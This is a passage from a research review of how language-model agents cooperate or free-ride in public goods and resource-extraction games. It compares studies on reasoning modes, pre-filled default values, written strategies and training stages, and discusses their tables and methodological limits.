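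Again, switching Gemini's reasoning on or off made little difference. In the repeated public goods game, Gemini earned 1.16 points a round with reasoning and 1.20 without, and under mediation it earned 1.33 either way. These earnings depend partly on its partners, so they don't measure exactly how much Gemini contributed.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents playing the prisoner's dilemma received a score for how similar their partner was to them. According to the paper's theory, a player facing the standard payoffs should be willing to cooperate once similarity reaches 50%. Gemini models behaved much the same at every level of reasoning effort, except that their shift from defecting to cooperating was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort. Extra reasoning made the models follow a threshold more closely but did not make them more selfish overall.

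Affonso compared standard and reasoning versions of three models on games that include three public goods games and a commons dilemma. Reasoning improved strategic play in all three pairs, but its effect on cooperation varied. Reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. Affonso averaged cooperation rates over all the rounds of a game, so R1 may have cooperated more because its choices could affect later rounds, unlike in Li and Shirado's one-shot games. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains their opposite results.

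Models that answer without reasoning don't always contribute steadily. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models with explicit reasoning removed in a repeated public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in practically every round, however much history the prompt contained. Llama-4-Scout contributed in every round when the prompt contained no history, but only about 70% of the time when it contained 80 rounds of history.

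### A public good that pays only after construction

Some public goods return nothing until a group has finished building them. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* models this with a construction phase, during which agents contribute and get nothing back. The game becomes profitable only if the group gets through this phase.

The experiment compared two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. The paper describes Qwen as strong at reasoning and Llama as more intuitive and better at following instructions. Qwen's agents gradually began free-riding and never finished construction, while Llama's reached the profitable stage. Specific numerical promises increased cooperation and made it more stable, but vague slogans helped only a little. Outside incentives could fail during construction, when resources were scarce, and groups that mixed different agents were more likely to finish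 construction.

The paper treats this as a failure of rational agents, but free-riding is less clearly the selfish choice in this game than in a one-shot public goods game. A selfish agent that looks ahead may do best by contributing if the others will contribute enough to finish construction with its help but not without it. Qwen's free-riding could reflect a short planning horizon or an expectation that the others will contribute little, rather than a correct calculation.

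Both models are also small and date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model like *o1*. They differ in developer, training data and style, any of which could explain why one group succeeded. The result shows that a model with stronger reasoning scores can do worse in such a game, but it is weak evidence of what reasoning itself contributed.

### Reasoning in a fishery

In extraction games, the first evidence comes from reruns of GovSim. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) tested three additional models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. These models did better than their baseline counterparts but needed more computing power, and models with reasoning-oriented training outperformed general-purpose models of similar size.

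Comparing models of similar size matters because larger models also tend to keep the fishery going longer. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training that produced it.

*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could also sustain the resource. It attributed most of the universalization prompt's benefit to the number in the prompt rather than to the moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

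This fits Piatti and colleagues' explanation that most agents failed to analyse the long-term effects of their harvests. A model that reasons step by step before every harvest may consider those effects without a reminder. In a one-shot public goods game, the same reasoning would show the model that it takes a loss on each point it contributes.

### Switching reasoning on within one model

Comparisons within a single model are more informative. Rehm ran the harshest version of the fishery with extended reasoning off and on. In this version, the lake can eventually feed only four of the five agents. The agents could propose and vote on laws in both conditions, and each model had five runs per condition.

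| Model | Survived without starvation, off | Survived without starvation, on | Rounds lasted, off | Rounds lasted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 40% | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 60% | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 60% | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0% | 40% | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.4 | 9.4 |
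| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 10.4 | 8.6 |

Reasoning raised the number of successful runs from one to eleven out of 40. It also reduced the share of rounds in which a group caught too much from 57.7% to 35.0%. But Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups lasted less than a third as long with reasoning on.

The overall improvement doesn't show that each agent fished with more restraint, because all eleven successful groups passed laws that removed members. Removing an agent ends its fishing, which can bring the group back within the limit even if everyone else catches as much as before. Groups with reasoning on enacted an average of 10.6 laws per run, compared with 3.7 for groups with it off, and were more willing to approve expulsions. Their total catch was no higher. Reasoning seems to have helped agents reach a difficult collective decision that they don't have to make in an ordinary fishery.

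Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment is a more direct test, because its agents can't pass laws or talk. More reasoning clearly helped only Gemini in it. An agent that calculates more carefully but still cares mainly about the next few rounds has little reason to change its behavior.

In Borah's experiments, being able to calculate regrowth wasn't enough to protect the resource. Six models answered 50 questions about how large the pool would be after a given set of harvests, and all were nearly perfect. In games with a powerful leader, scores on the reasoning tests correlated only weakly with how long the pool lasted. How much the leader took predicted this far better, with a correlation of −0.93 across six models. Even in games among equals, the reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

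### Calculation, training and stated goals

In the extractive studies, reasoning often improves restraint, but not for every model or in every setting. In the one-shot contributive studies, reasoning makes cooperation fall sharply in GPT-4o and slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while newer models that defect from the start have almost no room to fall. Both the free-riding and the improved restraint are explained more simply by models calculating their own gain than by a general tendency for reasoning to make them selfish.

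That explanation is probably incomplete. Differences between model families are sometimes larger than the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking contributed in 93% of Li and Shirado's trials, four times as often as DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. The instructions and examples that developers use in training may determine a model's goals, and reasoning may then help it achieve them more consistently. A model trained to give weight to others' payoffs could calculate perfectly and still contribute.

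The stated goals also differ between the two kinds of game. GovSim's agents aim to maximise long-term income, and *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reruns the game without discussion, tells each agent to maximise its long-run harvest. These instructions direct the agents' attention to the future before they start calculating. Li and Shirado's agents had no stated goal, and some reasoning models adopt a selfish one on their own. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote one reasoning trace that reads "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain is to free-ride", although their prompt had not asked for personal gain.

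A better test would give one model the same goal in both kinds of game and switch only its reasoning on or off. It would also need one-shot and repeated versions of each game. If calculation is responsible, the effect of reasoning should depend mainly on the number of rounds and how partners respond, and should differ little between giving and taking.

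## How favoured numbers and suggested values act in each game

An agent that answers without reasoning may give a number it tends to favour, or accept one that the interface has already filled in. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured both tendencies by having the same seven models play an extraction game and a threshold public goods game. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each made a single choice between 0 and 30 as one of four players. The researchers turned off the GPT models' reasoning and told every model to return only the choice it most preferred.

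### Two games on one scale

In the extraction game, a group that takes X tokens in total shares a reward of 2.3X − 0.025X² in proportion to what each player took. The social optimum is 11.5 tokens each and the Nash equilibrium is about 18.4. The reward is negative when the total exceeds 92, so if all four players take 30, each loses 21. The prompt lists the reward for totals of 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 120 but doesn't include the formula, so a model can see that heavy extraction leads to losses but would have to work out the best amount.

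In the contribution game, each player starts with 50 units in a private account and can pay up to 30 into a public one. If the payments total at least 60, all players keep everything left in their private accounts. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of what is left. The paper's main text describes a different rule, under which players recover their contributions if the group reaches 60 and forfeit them if it doesn't. The first rule applies because it comes from the prompt, which is all the models saw.

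Four players who contribute 15 each keep 35 each, while four who contribute nothing keep 5 each. A selfish player should give whatever the group still needs to reach 60, as long as that is no more than 30, because even a player who gives 30 keeps 20. If the others give less than 30 in total, or already give 60, a selfish player should give nothing. Contributing 15 each is therefore both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. But in the extraction game, a player whose partners each take 11.5 can gain by taking more.

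### How strongly a suggestion attracts a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The researchers read these probabilities directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. They did so once with no suggested value and again with a value already filled in, using a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18". They tested suggested values of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30 in the extraction game and 0, 15 and 30 in the contribution game.

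The main measure, net pull, is the probability that the model chooses the suggested value when the prompt includes it, minus the probability when the prompt doesn't. Llama 3.3 almost never contributed exactly 15 without a suggestion. When the prompt suggested 15, it did so practically every time, for a net pull of 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00. A net pull of zero means the suggestion didn't change the probability.

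After the suggested value came one of four sentences. The table shows the average net pull for each.

| Sentence after the suggested value | Extraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 0.703 | 0.433 |
| "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 0.415 | 0.149 |
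| "The system suggests" the value; "choose your preferred number" | 0.699 | 0.321 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose another number. The one that most emphasises this freedom produced the lowest average in both games. In the extraction game, it weakened the pull of both the harmful values and the socially best value, 11. Compared with the first wording, naming the system as the source of the suggestion increased the pull in the extraction game but reduced it in the contribution game.

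Individual models could change far more than the averages did. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with probability of at least 0.99 under three of the wordings and 0.00 under the permissive one.

Suggestions had less effect when the researchers allowed only the answers 0, 15 and 30. Suggestions had more effect when they differed from the tested value that the model already favoured. In the extraction game, for example, the average net pull was 0.58 for conflicting suggestions and 0.25 for suggestions that matched the favoured value. Part of this gap arises because a number that already has a probability of 0.6 can gain at most 0.4.

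A habit of accepting a suggested 30 makes a model look greedy in the extraction game and generous in the contribution game.

### Models that follow suggestions in only one game

Three models responded to suggestions very differently in the two games. Under the first wording, GPT-5.4's average net pull was 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game. Gemma 4's averages were 0.61 and 0.00 respectively, and its contributions didn't respond to suggestions under any wording. Llama 3.3's average was higher in the contribution game, at 0.97, than in the extraction game, at 0.35.

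The five models other than GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 average about the same in both games, at 0.48 for extraction and 0.52 for contribution. The weaker pull in the contribution game under this wording therefore comes from those two models and isn't a general feature of contributing.

GPT-5.4 accepted a suggestion that favoured itself, but it must also have followed suggestions of restraint to some extent. It readily took 30 tokens when the prompt suggested 30, and it ignored suggestions to contribute 15 or 30. However, its average net pull for the other five extraction values was 0.56. That is too high to have come from 18, 23 and 26 alone, because it chose 26 with a probability of only 0.27 when the prompt suggested it.

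Llama 3.3's response depended more on which number was suggested. It followed a suggestion to take 18 but had a probability of at most 0.01 of taking 26, whatever the wording. No benchmark in the game recommends 26, and the researchers included it to test whether models would follow a suggestion that had no other support. GPT-5.1 took 26 with a probability of at least 0.92 under every wording.

Reasoning might weaken these effects without removing them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, buy groceries in a simulated online shop. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. When the shop preselected a product, agents kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning effort, against 50% expected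 by chance. But choosing between two kinds of pasta involves no conflict with anyone else's interests, so reasoning could matter more in a social dilemma.

### The comparison with people

For a human comparison, *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 412 people played a version of the extraction game with the same payoffs, in fixed groups of four. For the first five of ten rounds, some participants saw 11 already filled in, some saw 23, and the rest saw no value. In the first round, people without a suggestion took 14.42 tokens on average.

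The table compares people's first-round shifts with the models' single choices. The "share of distance" is how far the average moved towards the suggested value, where 1 means it reached that value.

| Suggested value | People: shift | People: share of distance | Models: shift | Models: share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1.50 | 0.44 | −5.51 | 1.10 |
| 23 | +5.38 | 0.63 | +3.34 | 0.59 |

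Models moved much further than people towards the cooperative value, and slightly less far towards the exploitative one. The 1.10 figure needs some caution because it averages seven ratios, and a small change can produce a very large ratio for a model that already took close to 11 tokens.

These results only partly agree with *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), which found that leading models responded far more than people to defaults and other nudges in a task adapted from human research. People and models also received different instructions in the extraction game. People saw the filled-in number without any of the four added sentences, whose wording greatly affected the models. They had to choose a number from 1 to 30, so extracting nothing wasn't an option, and they had a calculator for trying out possible payoffs.

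Among people, the suggestion of 11 stopped making a significant difference after the third round, but the suggestion of 23 raised extraction in all five rounds in which it appeared. Neither had a lasting effect once the researchers removed it. The models made only one choice each, so it isn't known whether their shifts would also fade.

The contribution game has no matching human group. The closest evidence comes from *Nudge for (the Public) Good* (Fosgaard and Piovesan, 2015), in which people played a public goods game with default strategies already filled in. Most participants didn't adopt the default numbers, but the defaults still influenced the strategies they stated. People who had seen a free-riding default were also less cooperative in a later repeated game without defaults.

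### Favoured numbers without a suggestion

A supplementary table lists which of the tested values each model was most likely to choose when the prompt suggested no value. Montero-Porras and colleagues use this list to decide whether a suggestion agreed with a model's existing inclination. Comparing the favoured values across games, which they don't do, gives a rough check on whether models favour the same number when giving as when taking.

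The earnings below are what each player would get if four copies of the model all chose its favoured value.

| Model | Favoured extraction | Favoured contribution | Extraction earnings | Contribution earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30 | 30 | −21 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano | 30 | 0 | −21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 35 |

Four of the seven models favoured the same number in both games. Three of them favoured 0, so they showed restraint when extracting and free-rode when contributing. GPT-5.1 favoured 30, so it took as much as it could when extracting and gave as much as it could when contributing. Only GPT-5.1 fits the conjecture that agents which overuse a resource may contribute well. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano chose selfishly in both games, and Llama 3.3 chose cooperatively in both.

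Agents can also take too little in the extraction game. If everyone takes 0, nobody earns anything, which is worse for the group than the selfish equilibrium. Four agents that always chose 15, the middle of the scale, would do well in both games. They would earn 12 each from extraction, where the group's maximum is about 13.2 each, and end up with 35 each in the contribution game.

Four of the seven models favoured the same number in both games, which is weak evidence that models carry favourite numbers between games. Five favoured 0 when contributing and four favoured 0 when extracting, so pairing the two lists of favourites at random would give 3.3 matches on average.

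The list also covers only the values that the researchers tested, so a model's real favourite may be another number. GPT-5.4's net pull of 0.95 towards taking 30 means that its probability of choosing 30 without a suggestion was at most about 0.05. The other five tested values were no more likely, so at least about 70% of its probability must have been on untested numbers. For Llama 3.3 in the contribution game, that share is nearly 100%. It counts as cooperative there only because 15 was slightly more likely than 0 or 30, although it almost never chose any of the three.

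The evidence that GPT-5.1 prefers 30 is stronger. The researchers' second measure divides by the distance between a model's unprompted answers and the suggested value. For GPT-5.1, it gave very large negative values in both games, which happens when that distance is close to zero.

Studies of number choice outside games suggest that models may favour 17. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked three related Qwen3 models for a number between 1 and 30. Two of them gave 17 a probability of about 0.8 relative to the other numbers in the range, and the third was split almost evenly between 15 and 17. If any of the seven models has a similar habit in these games, it would go undetected because 17 wasn't among the tested values.

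A general preference for certain numbers doesn't explain GPT-5.1's choices, though. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated how 18 families of open-weight models choose when asked for a random integer. Instruction-tuned models almost never chose either end of the range and rarely chose multiples of ten. GPT-5.1 strongly preferred 30, which is both an endpoint and a multiple of ten. It wasn't in that study, but its preference suggests that something in the game prompts influenced its answer.

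The two games also have different payoffs, so even a clear pattern across them wouldn't isolate the effect of giving. A model may favour 0 in the contribution game because it expects its partners to contribute too little to reach the target, so that choice isn't clear evidence of selfishness.

A single choice may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves over several rounds. Affonso found that GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time in repeated cooperation games, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. This makes it hard to call GPT-5.4 generally selfish because of its favoured values in two one-shot games.

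## The same models tested on both kinds of game

If the tendencies that ruin a shared resource also help agents contribute, models that play both games should generally cooperate more when they contribute than when they extract, or the models that extract the most should also contribute the most. If models instead have a general disposition to cooperate, their cooperation rankings in the two games should roughly match.

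Montero-Porras and colleagues tested only seven models, with one choice per game, which is too little data to tell whether models cooperate differently in the two kinds of game. Abels and colleagues also ran both kinds, but used the choices to estimate each model's preferences. Three other studies from 2026 allow a broader comparison.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a renewable-resource game, each lasting 20 rounds. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under a "collective" instruction and 512 under a "selfish" one, then turned them into code. The researchers used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective or "opportunistic" for selfish, to avoid depending on a single word. The players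 can't communicate, and after each round they learn only how many of the others cooperated.

In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical selfish strategy keeps its unit in the first round and contributes only after two consecutive rounds in which at least half of the others contributed. A group of copies of this strategy would never contribute, because each copy contributes only after others have. Claude's most typical collective strategy contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the others do. Below that level, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps from 70% to 25%.

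Players have two options in each game. In the public goods game, they contribute one unit or keep it, and the software doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 units if at least half of the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep 1 unit either way. In the shared-resource game with four players, the stock starts at 16 units, and each player either holds back by taking an eighth of it or takes a quarter. If R units are left, the stock grows by 2R(1 − R/16), but never beyond 16 units.

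The table shows what a cooperator and a defector each receive in the first round of a four-player game.

| Cooperators | Public goods | Collective risk | Resource | Stock in next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 / – | 2 / – | 2 / – | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 5.5 |
| 0 | – / 1 | – / 1 | – / 4 | 0 |

For example, if two of the four players hold back, they take 2 units each from the resource and the other two take 4 each. That leaves 4 units, which grow by 6 to make 10.

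If the other three players always cooperate, a player earns more by being selfish in every round than by cooperating until the last one, but the advantage is smaller in the resource game than in the public goods game. In the public goods game, a player who never contributes earns 50 units over the 20 rounds, compared with 40.5 for one who contributes until the last round. In the resource game, a player who always takes the larger share earns about 46 units, compared with 42 for one who holds back until the last round.

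### What the cooperation rates measure

The table gives the average cooperation rate for each set of strategies.

| Strategies | Public goods | Collective risk | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| Claude, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

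Willis and colleagues calculated these rates by testing each strategy against every possible history of a four-player game lasting seven rounds, not from actual play. Between zero and three of the other players can cooperate in each past round, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 histories. The average counts them all equally, however unlikely they are. The last round therefore gets 75% of the weight, because 4,096 of the histories lead up to it, while the first round has only one.

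Gemini's selfish strategies contribute in only 14% of public goods histories, but they contribute far more often than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last. They are also much more likely to contribute in the first round, which makes a large difference in actual play because it gives the other players a reason to keep contributing.

The measure also works differently in the two games. A strategy that followed the best plan for the group would score 100% in the public goods game but only 25% in the resource game, where that plan is to take everything in the last round. A lower rate in the resource game is therefore weak evidence of greed. But this difference explains little of the fall from 68% to 51% in Claude's collective strategies, because only Gemini's collective strategies tended strongly to defect in the last round.

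The rankings conflict on whether models have a general disposition to cooperate. Among the collective strategies, Gemini's cooperate least in both games, which is consistent with such a disposition. Among the selfish strategies, the order reverses. Gemini's cooperate most in the public goods game and least in the resource game, while Claude's do the opposite. But three models would fall in exactly the opposite order one time in six by chance, and only one percentage point separates Claude from GPT in the public goods game.

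Selfish strategies from Claude and GPT also held back from taking the shared resource more often than they contributed in the public goods game, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. This is probably because the resource strategies depend mainly on how much stock is left, and less on what the other players do. Claude's selfish strategies take a lot at first and hold back more in later rounds, when the stock is probably running low. The pool in a public goods game starts empty each round, so a selfish player has no shrinking stock to respond to.

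The word "collective" had a different effect in the two games. In the resource game, all three models' strategies for it were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three cooperative words, while in the public goods game they were closer to the cooperative ones. The models may have treated "collective" as an instruction to maximise the group's total, which in the resource game includes taking everything at the end.

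### Welfare in actual play

Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They then measured each group's welfare efficiency, which is its total payoff rescaled from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best).

Efficiency means something different in each game. In the public goods game, each contribution adds one unit to the group's total, so an efficiency of 65% means that players contributed in 65% of their choices. In the resource game, if fewer than two-thirds of the players hold back in every round, players take more than regrows and the stock shrinks towards zero. The payoff rules give the following efficiencies when the same share of players cooperates throughout.

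| Share cooperating in every round | Public goods efficiency | Resource efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 67% | 67% | 42% |
| 75% | 75% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% |

Gemini's groups did best in the public goods game and achieved good efficiency even when every strategy was selfish. Efficiency in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies was around 40%, and GPT's mostly selfish groups came close to the worst possible outcome.

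In the resource game, Gemini's groups of four also did well whatever the mix. But in groups of 64, even its collective strategies reached only 50% efficiency, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well in groups of every size. So Gemini, which had the best record in the public goods game, had the worst record in the resource game when groups were large. This is the closest the study comes to a reversal, but it involves only one model and does not appear in small groups.

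In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective, since contributions beyond the required number are wasted. Claude's groups did well with about 40% collective strategies, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

### When users copy whoever earns the most

An assistant's users may switch to whatever seems to work for others. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each with one of the three models and a collective or selfish instruction. After playing in groups, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

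| Game and group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with a collective instruction | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Resource, 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Public goods, 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Resource, 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |

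In groups of four, players contributed in 65% of their choices in the public goods game. An efficiency of 91% in the resource game requires more cooperation than that. If the share of players who limited their extraction was steady, it must have been well over three-quarters. Small groups therefore showed more restraint than generosity, contrary to the conjecture. However, 84% of users in the resource game ended up with Gemini, compared with 44% in the public goods game, so this isn't a clean comparison of the same agents.

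Strategies based on a selfish instruction could still sustain the shared resource. When the researchers made users more likely to copy high earners, 87% of users settled on selfish Gemini strategies in the four-player resource game, and efficiency rose to 94%. In the public goods game, the same change reduced efficiency to 49%.

In groups of 64, contributions nearly vanished. The resource game's efficiency of 15% was also poor, but a group would achieve roughly that if half its players held back throughout, or if all of them held back for three rounds and then took everything. Large groups, too, may therefore have sustained restraint better than contributions. In both games, a selfish player has less reason to cooperate in a larger group. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, and the benefit of leaving stock to regrow shrinks similarly.

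These populations show what imitation would favour under simple rules, not what users will do. The simulation ignores the cost of switching and assumes that users choose a model only for its earnings. The strategies are fixed during a game and can respond only to events that their code anticipates.

### Small models that choose high numbers everywhere

Kumar and colleagues tested more models than Willis and colleagues, but none of the closed ones. An early version of their study covers 35 open-weight models and a later one 41. Besides the resource game, with and without punishment, and the public goods game, the models played three others:

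- In the collective-risk game, ten players have ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens between them, or face a 50% chance of losing their savings.
- In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort that any player chooses, so high effort pays only if all ten players choose it.
- In the O-ring game, players draw on a shared pool to do their part of a joint product, which fails if any one part is poor enough.

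The resource game is a linear public goods game framed as taking from a shared pool. Each token left in the pool returns 0.3 to the player who leaves it and 3 in total to the group of ten. In the public goods game, each token contributed to a five-member group pool returns 0.4 to the contributor and 2 in total to the group. Players can also contribute to a global pool, where each token returns 0.15 to the contributor and 1.5 in total to all ten players.

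Several small models extracted the most from the shared resource and also contributed the most to the threshold good in the collective-risk game. Those that extracted 9.5 to 10 tokens out of a possible 10 included Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B. In the collective-risk game, small models contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round. Larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Phi-4, extracted 4.1 to 5.3 tokens and contributed 1.0 to 2.1.

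This looks like a preference for high numbers rather than a useful willingness to contribute. Ten players need to give an average of one token a round to reach the target, so the small models contributed about nine times what was needed. They also chose an effort of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, where the highest number happens to be best for everyone. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between the games and default to extreme choices.

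The same pattern might not hold in the linear public goods game, where high contributions would help the group. The study plots each model's behaviour in every game but doesn't rank the models or report a correlation between extraction and contribution. Its figures for small and large models don't include the public goods game.

Across all the models, choices were somewhat closer to the social optimum in the public goods game than in the resource game. On a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, the difference was about 0.10 after adjusting for model size, family and prompting. This slightly supports the conjecture, but a player also gives up slightly more by leaving a token in the resource than by contributing one to the group pool. The prompts add some uncertainty because one version of the public goods instructions gives the group size as eight and another as five.

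There is also modest evidence of a general disposition. Averaged over all six games, OLMo models were 0.13 closer to the optimum than expected for their size, while Nemotron and GPT-OSS models were 0.05 further away. The differences between games were much larger, up to 0.54. An average over six games also doesn't show that a model family cooperated in each one, and the researchers found no uniform tendency to favour the group.

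### Cooperation in games and performance in teams

If models have a general disposition to cooperate, it might also affect how well they work together. Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, with a shared budget for computing costs. Another model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers estimated how these grades varied with behaviour in the six games, adjusting for model size and scores on general ability tests.

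The estimates don't follow the pattern expected from a single cooperative disposition. If contributing more goes with better reports, such a disposition should make extracting more go with worse ones.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting more from the resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
| Contributing more to the group pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

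Models that extracted more and models that contributed more both tended to write less accurate but higher-quality reports. Only completeness differed in direction, tending to rise with extraction and fall with contribution.

The individual figures deserve little weight. Grades run from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.651 for each standard deviation of extraction is implausibly large. For extraction in the version of the game with punishment, the quality estimate is −0.520. A model that extracts heavily in one version probably does so in the other, which would make the two estimates hard to separate. Drawing more from the pool in the O-ring game was the only behaviour associated with worse results on all three measures. The study therefore supports the idea that behaviour in games carries some information about teamwork, but not the idea that contribution and restraint measure the same trait.

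### Contribution and restraint before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three successive stages of training: after learning to continue text, after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The 21 versions all had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The prompt gave them a 99% chance of another round and the goal of reaching the highest long-run total.

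In both games, only the players' knowledge of past choices carries over from one round to the next. In the public goods game, three or five players each contribute one unit or keep it. In the resource game, three players choose between low and high extraction, and each unit is worth less the more the group takes. Neither game has a stock that can run out, so the comparison avoids one of the main differences between the usual public goods game and a fishery.

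The table shows average cooperation over all the payoffs that the researchers tested.

| Training stage | Contributed | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on text | 58% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 38% | 31% |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | 37% | 23% |

After fine-tuning, models contributed to a public good more often than they limited what they took from a shared resource, as the conjecture predicts. But contributing also benefited the group more than restraint did. In one of the public goods settings, each player earns 80% more if all three contribute than if none do (1.8 versus 1.0). In one of the resource settings, each player earns 22% more if everyone shows restraint than if no one does (3.3 versus 2.7). The models may therefore have cooperated more in the public goods games because the benefit was larger, not because they treat giving and taking differently.

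Comparing the versions gives the best evidence for a general disposition. Across all 21 versions, the correlation between contributing and holding back is 0.74, calculated from the rates that Liu and colleagues published. It would be negative if the versions that contributed more tended to hold back less. Much of the correlation comes from three models trained only on text, which chose the cooperative option most of the time in both games and responded little to the payoffs. They may have been repeating the same kind of answer without weighing the choice.

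Among the 14 versions with further training, the correlation is only 0.41, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. For example, the final version of Zephyr-7B contributed 89% of the time and held back 31% of the time, while the fine-tuned version of DeepSeekMath-7B contributed 36% of the time and held back 59%. Changes within a family are more consistent. Contribution and restraint moved in the same direction between fine-tuning and the final stage in five of the seven families.

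The prospect of another round also affected models differently in the two games. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave each version the same past records and asked for one choice. They described the round either as the last or as very likely to lead to another, with the goal of earning the most in the long run. Mentioning a likely next round raised restraint from 44% to 59% but left contributions at about 73%. The difference was larger at the final stage of training, where restraint rose by 25 percentage points and contributions fell by 4.

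The rules don't explain this difference, because in both games a choice affects later payoffs only through the other players' reactions. Models may have learned from their training text to consider the future when sharing a resource, and may do so even in a game where the resource can't run out. If so, a prompt about long-run income, like the one in GovSim, would encourage restraint more effectively than contributions.

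## Whether selfish preferences or short planning explain the choices

When an agent empties a shared lake, its catch doesn't show whether it gives no weight to the other fishers or isn't considering next month. A fisher in GovSim who valued everyone's catch equally but considered only the current month would have no reason to leave any fish in the water, because they would feed nobody that month. A selfish fisher who planned a year ahead but expected the others to take everything would also take as much as possible.

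The conjecture depends on whether selfishness or short planning explains the choices. A selfish model would harvest heavily and contribute nothing to a one-shot public good. Short planning does harm only in the fishery, so a short-sighted model that cared about the others could overfish and still contribute well. Piatti and colleagues attribute the collapses in GovSim to poor foresight, which leaves that possibility open.

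### Why choices alone don't settle it

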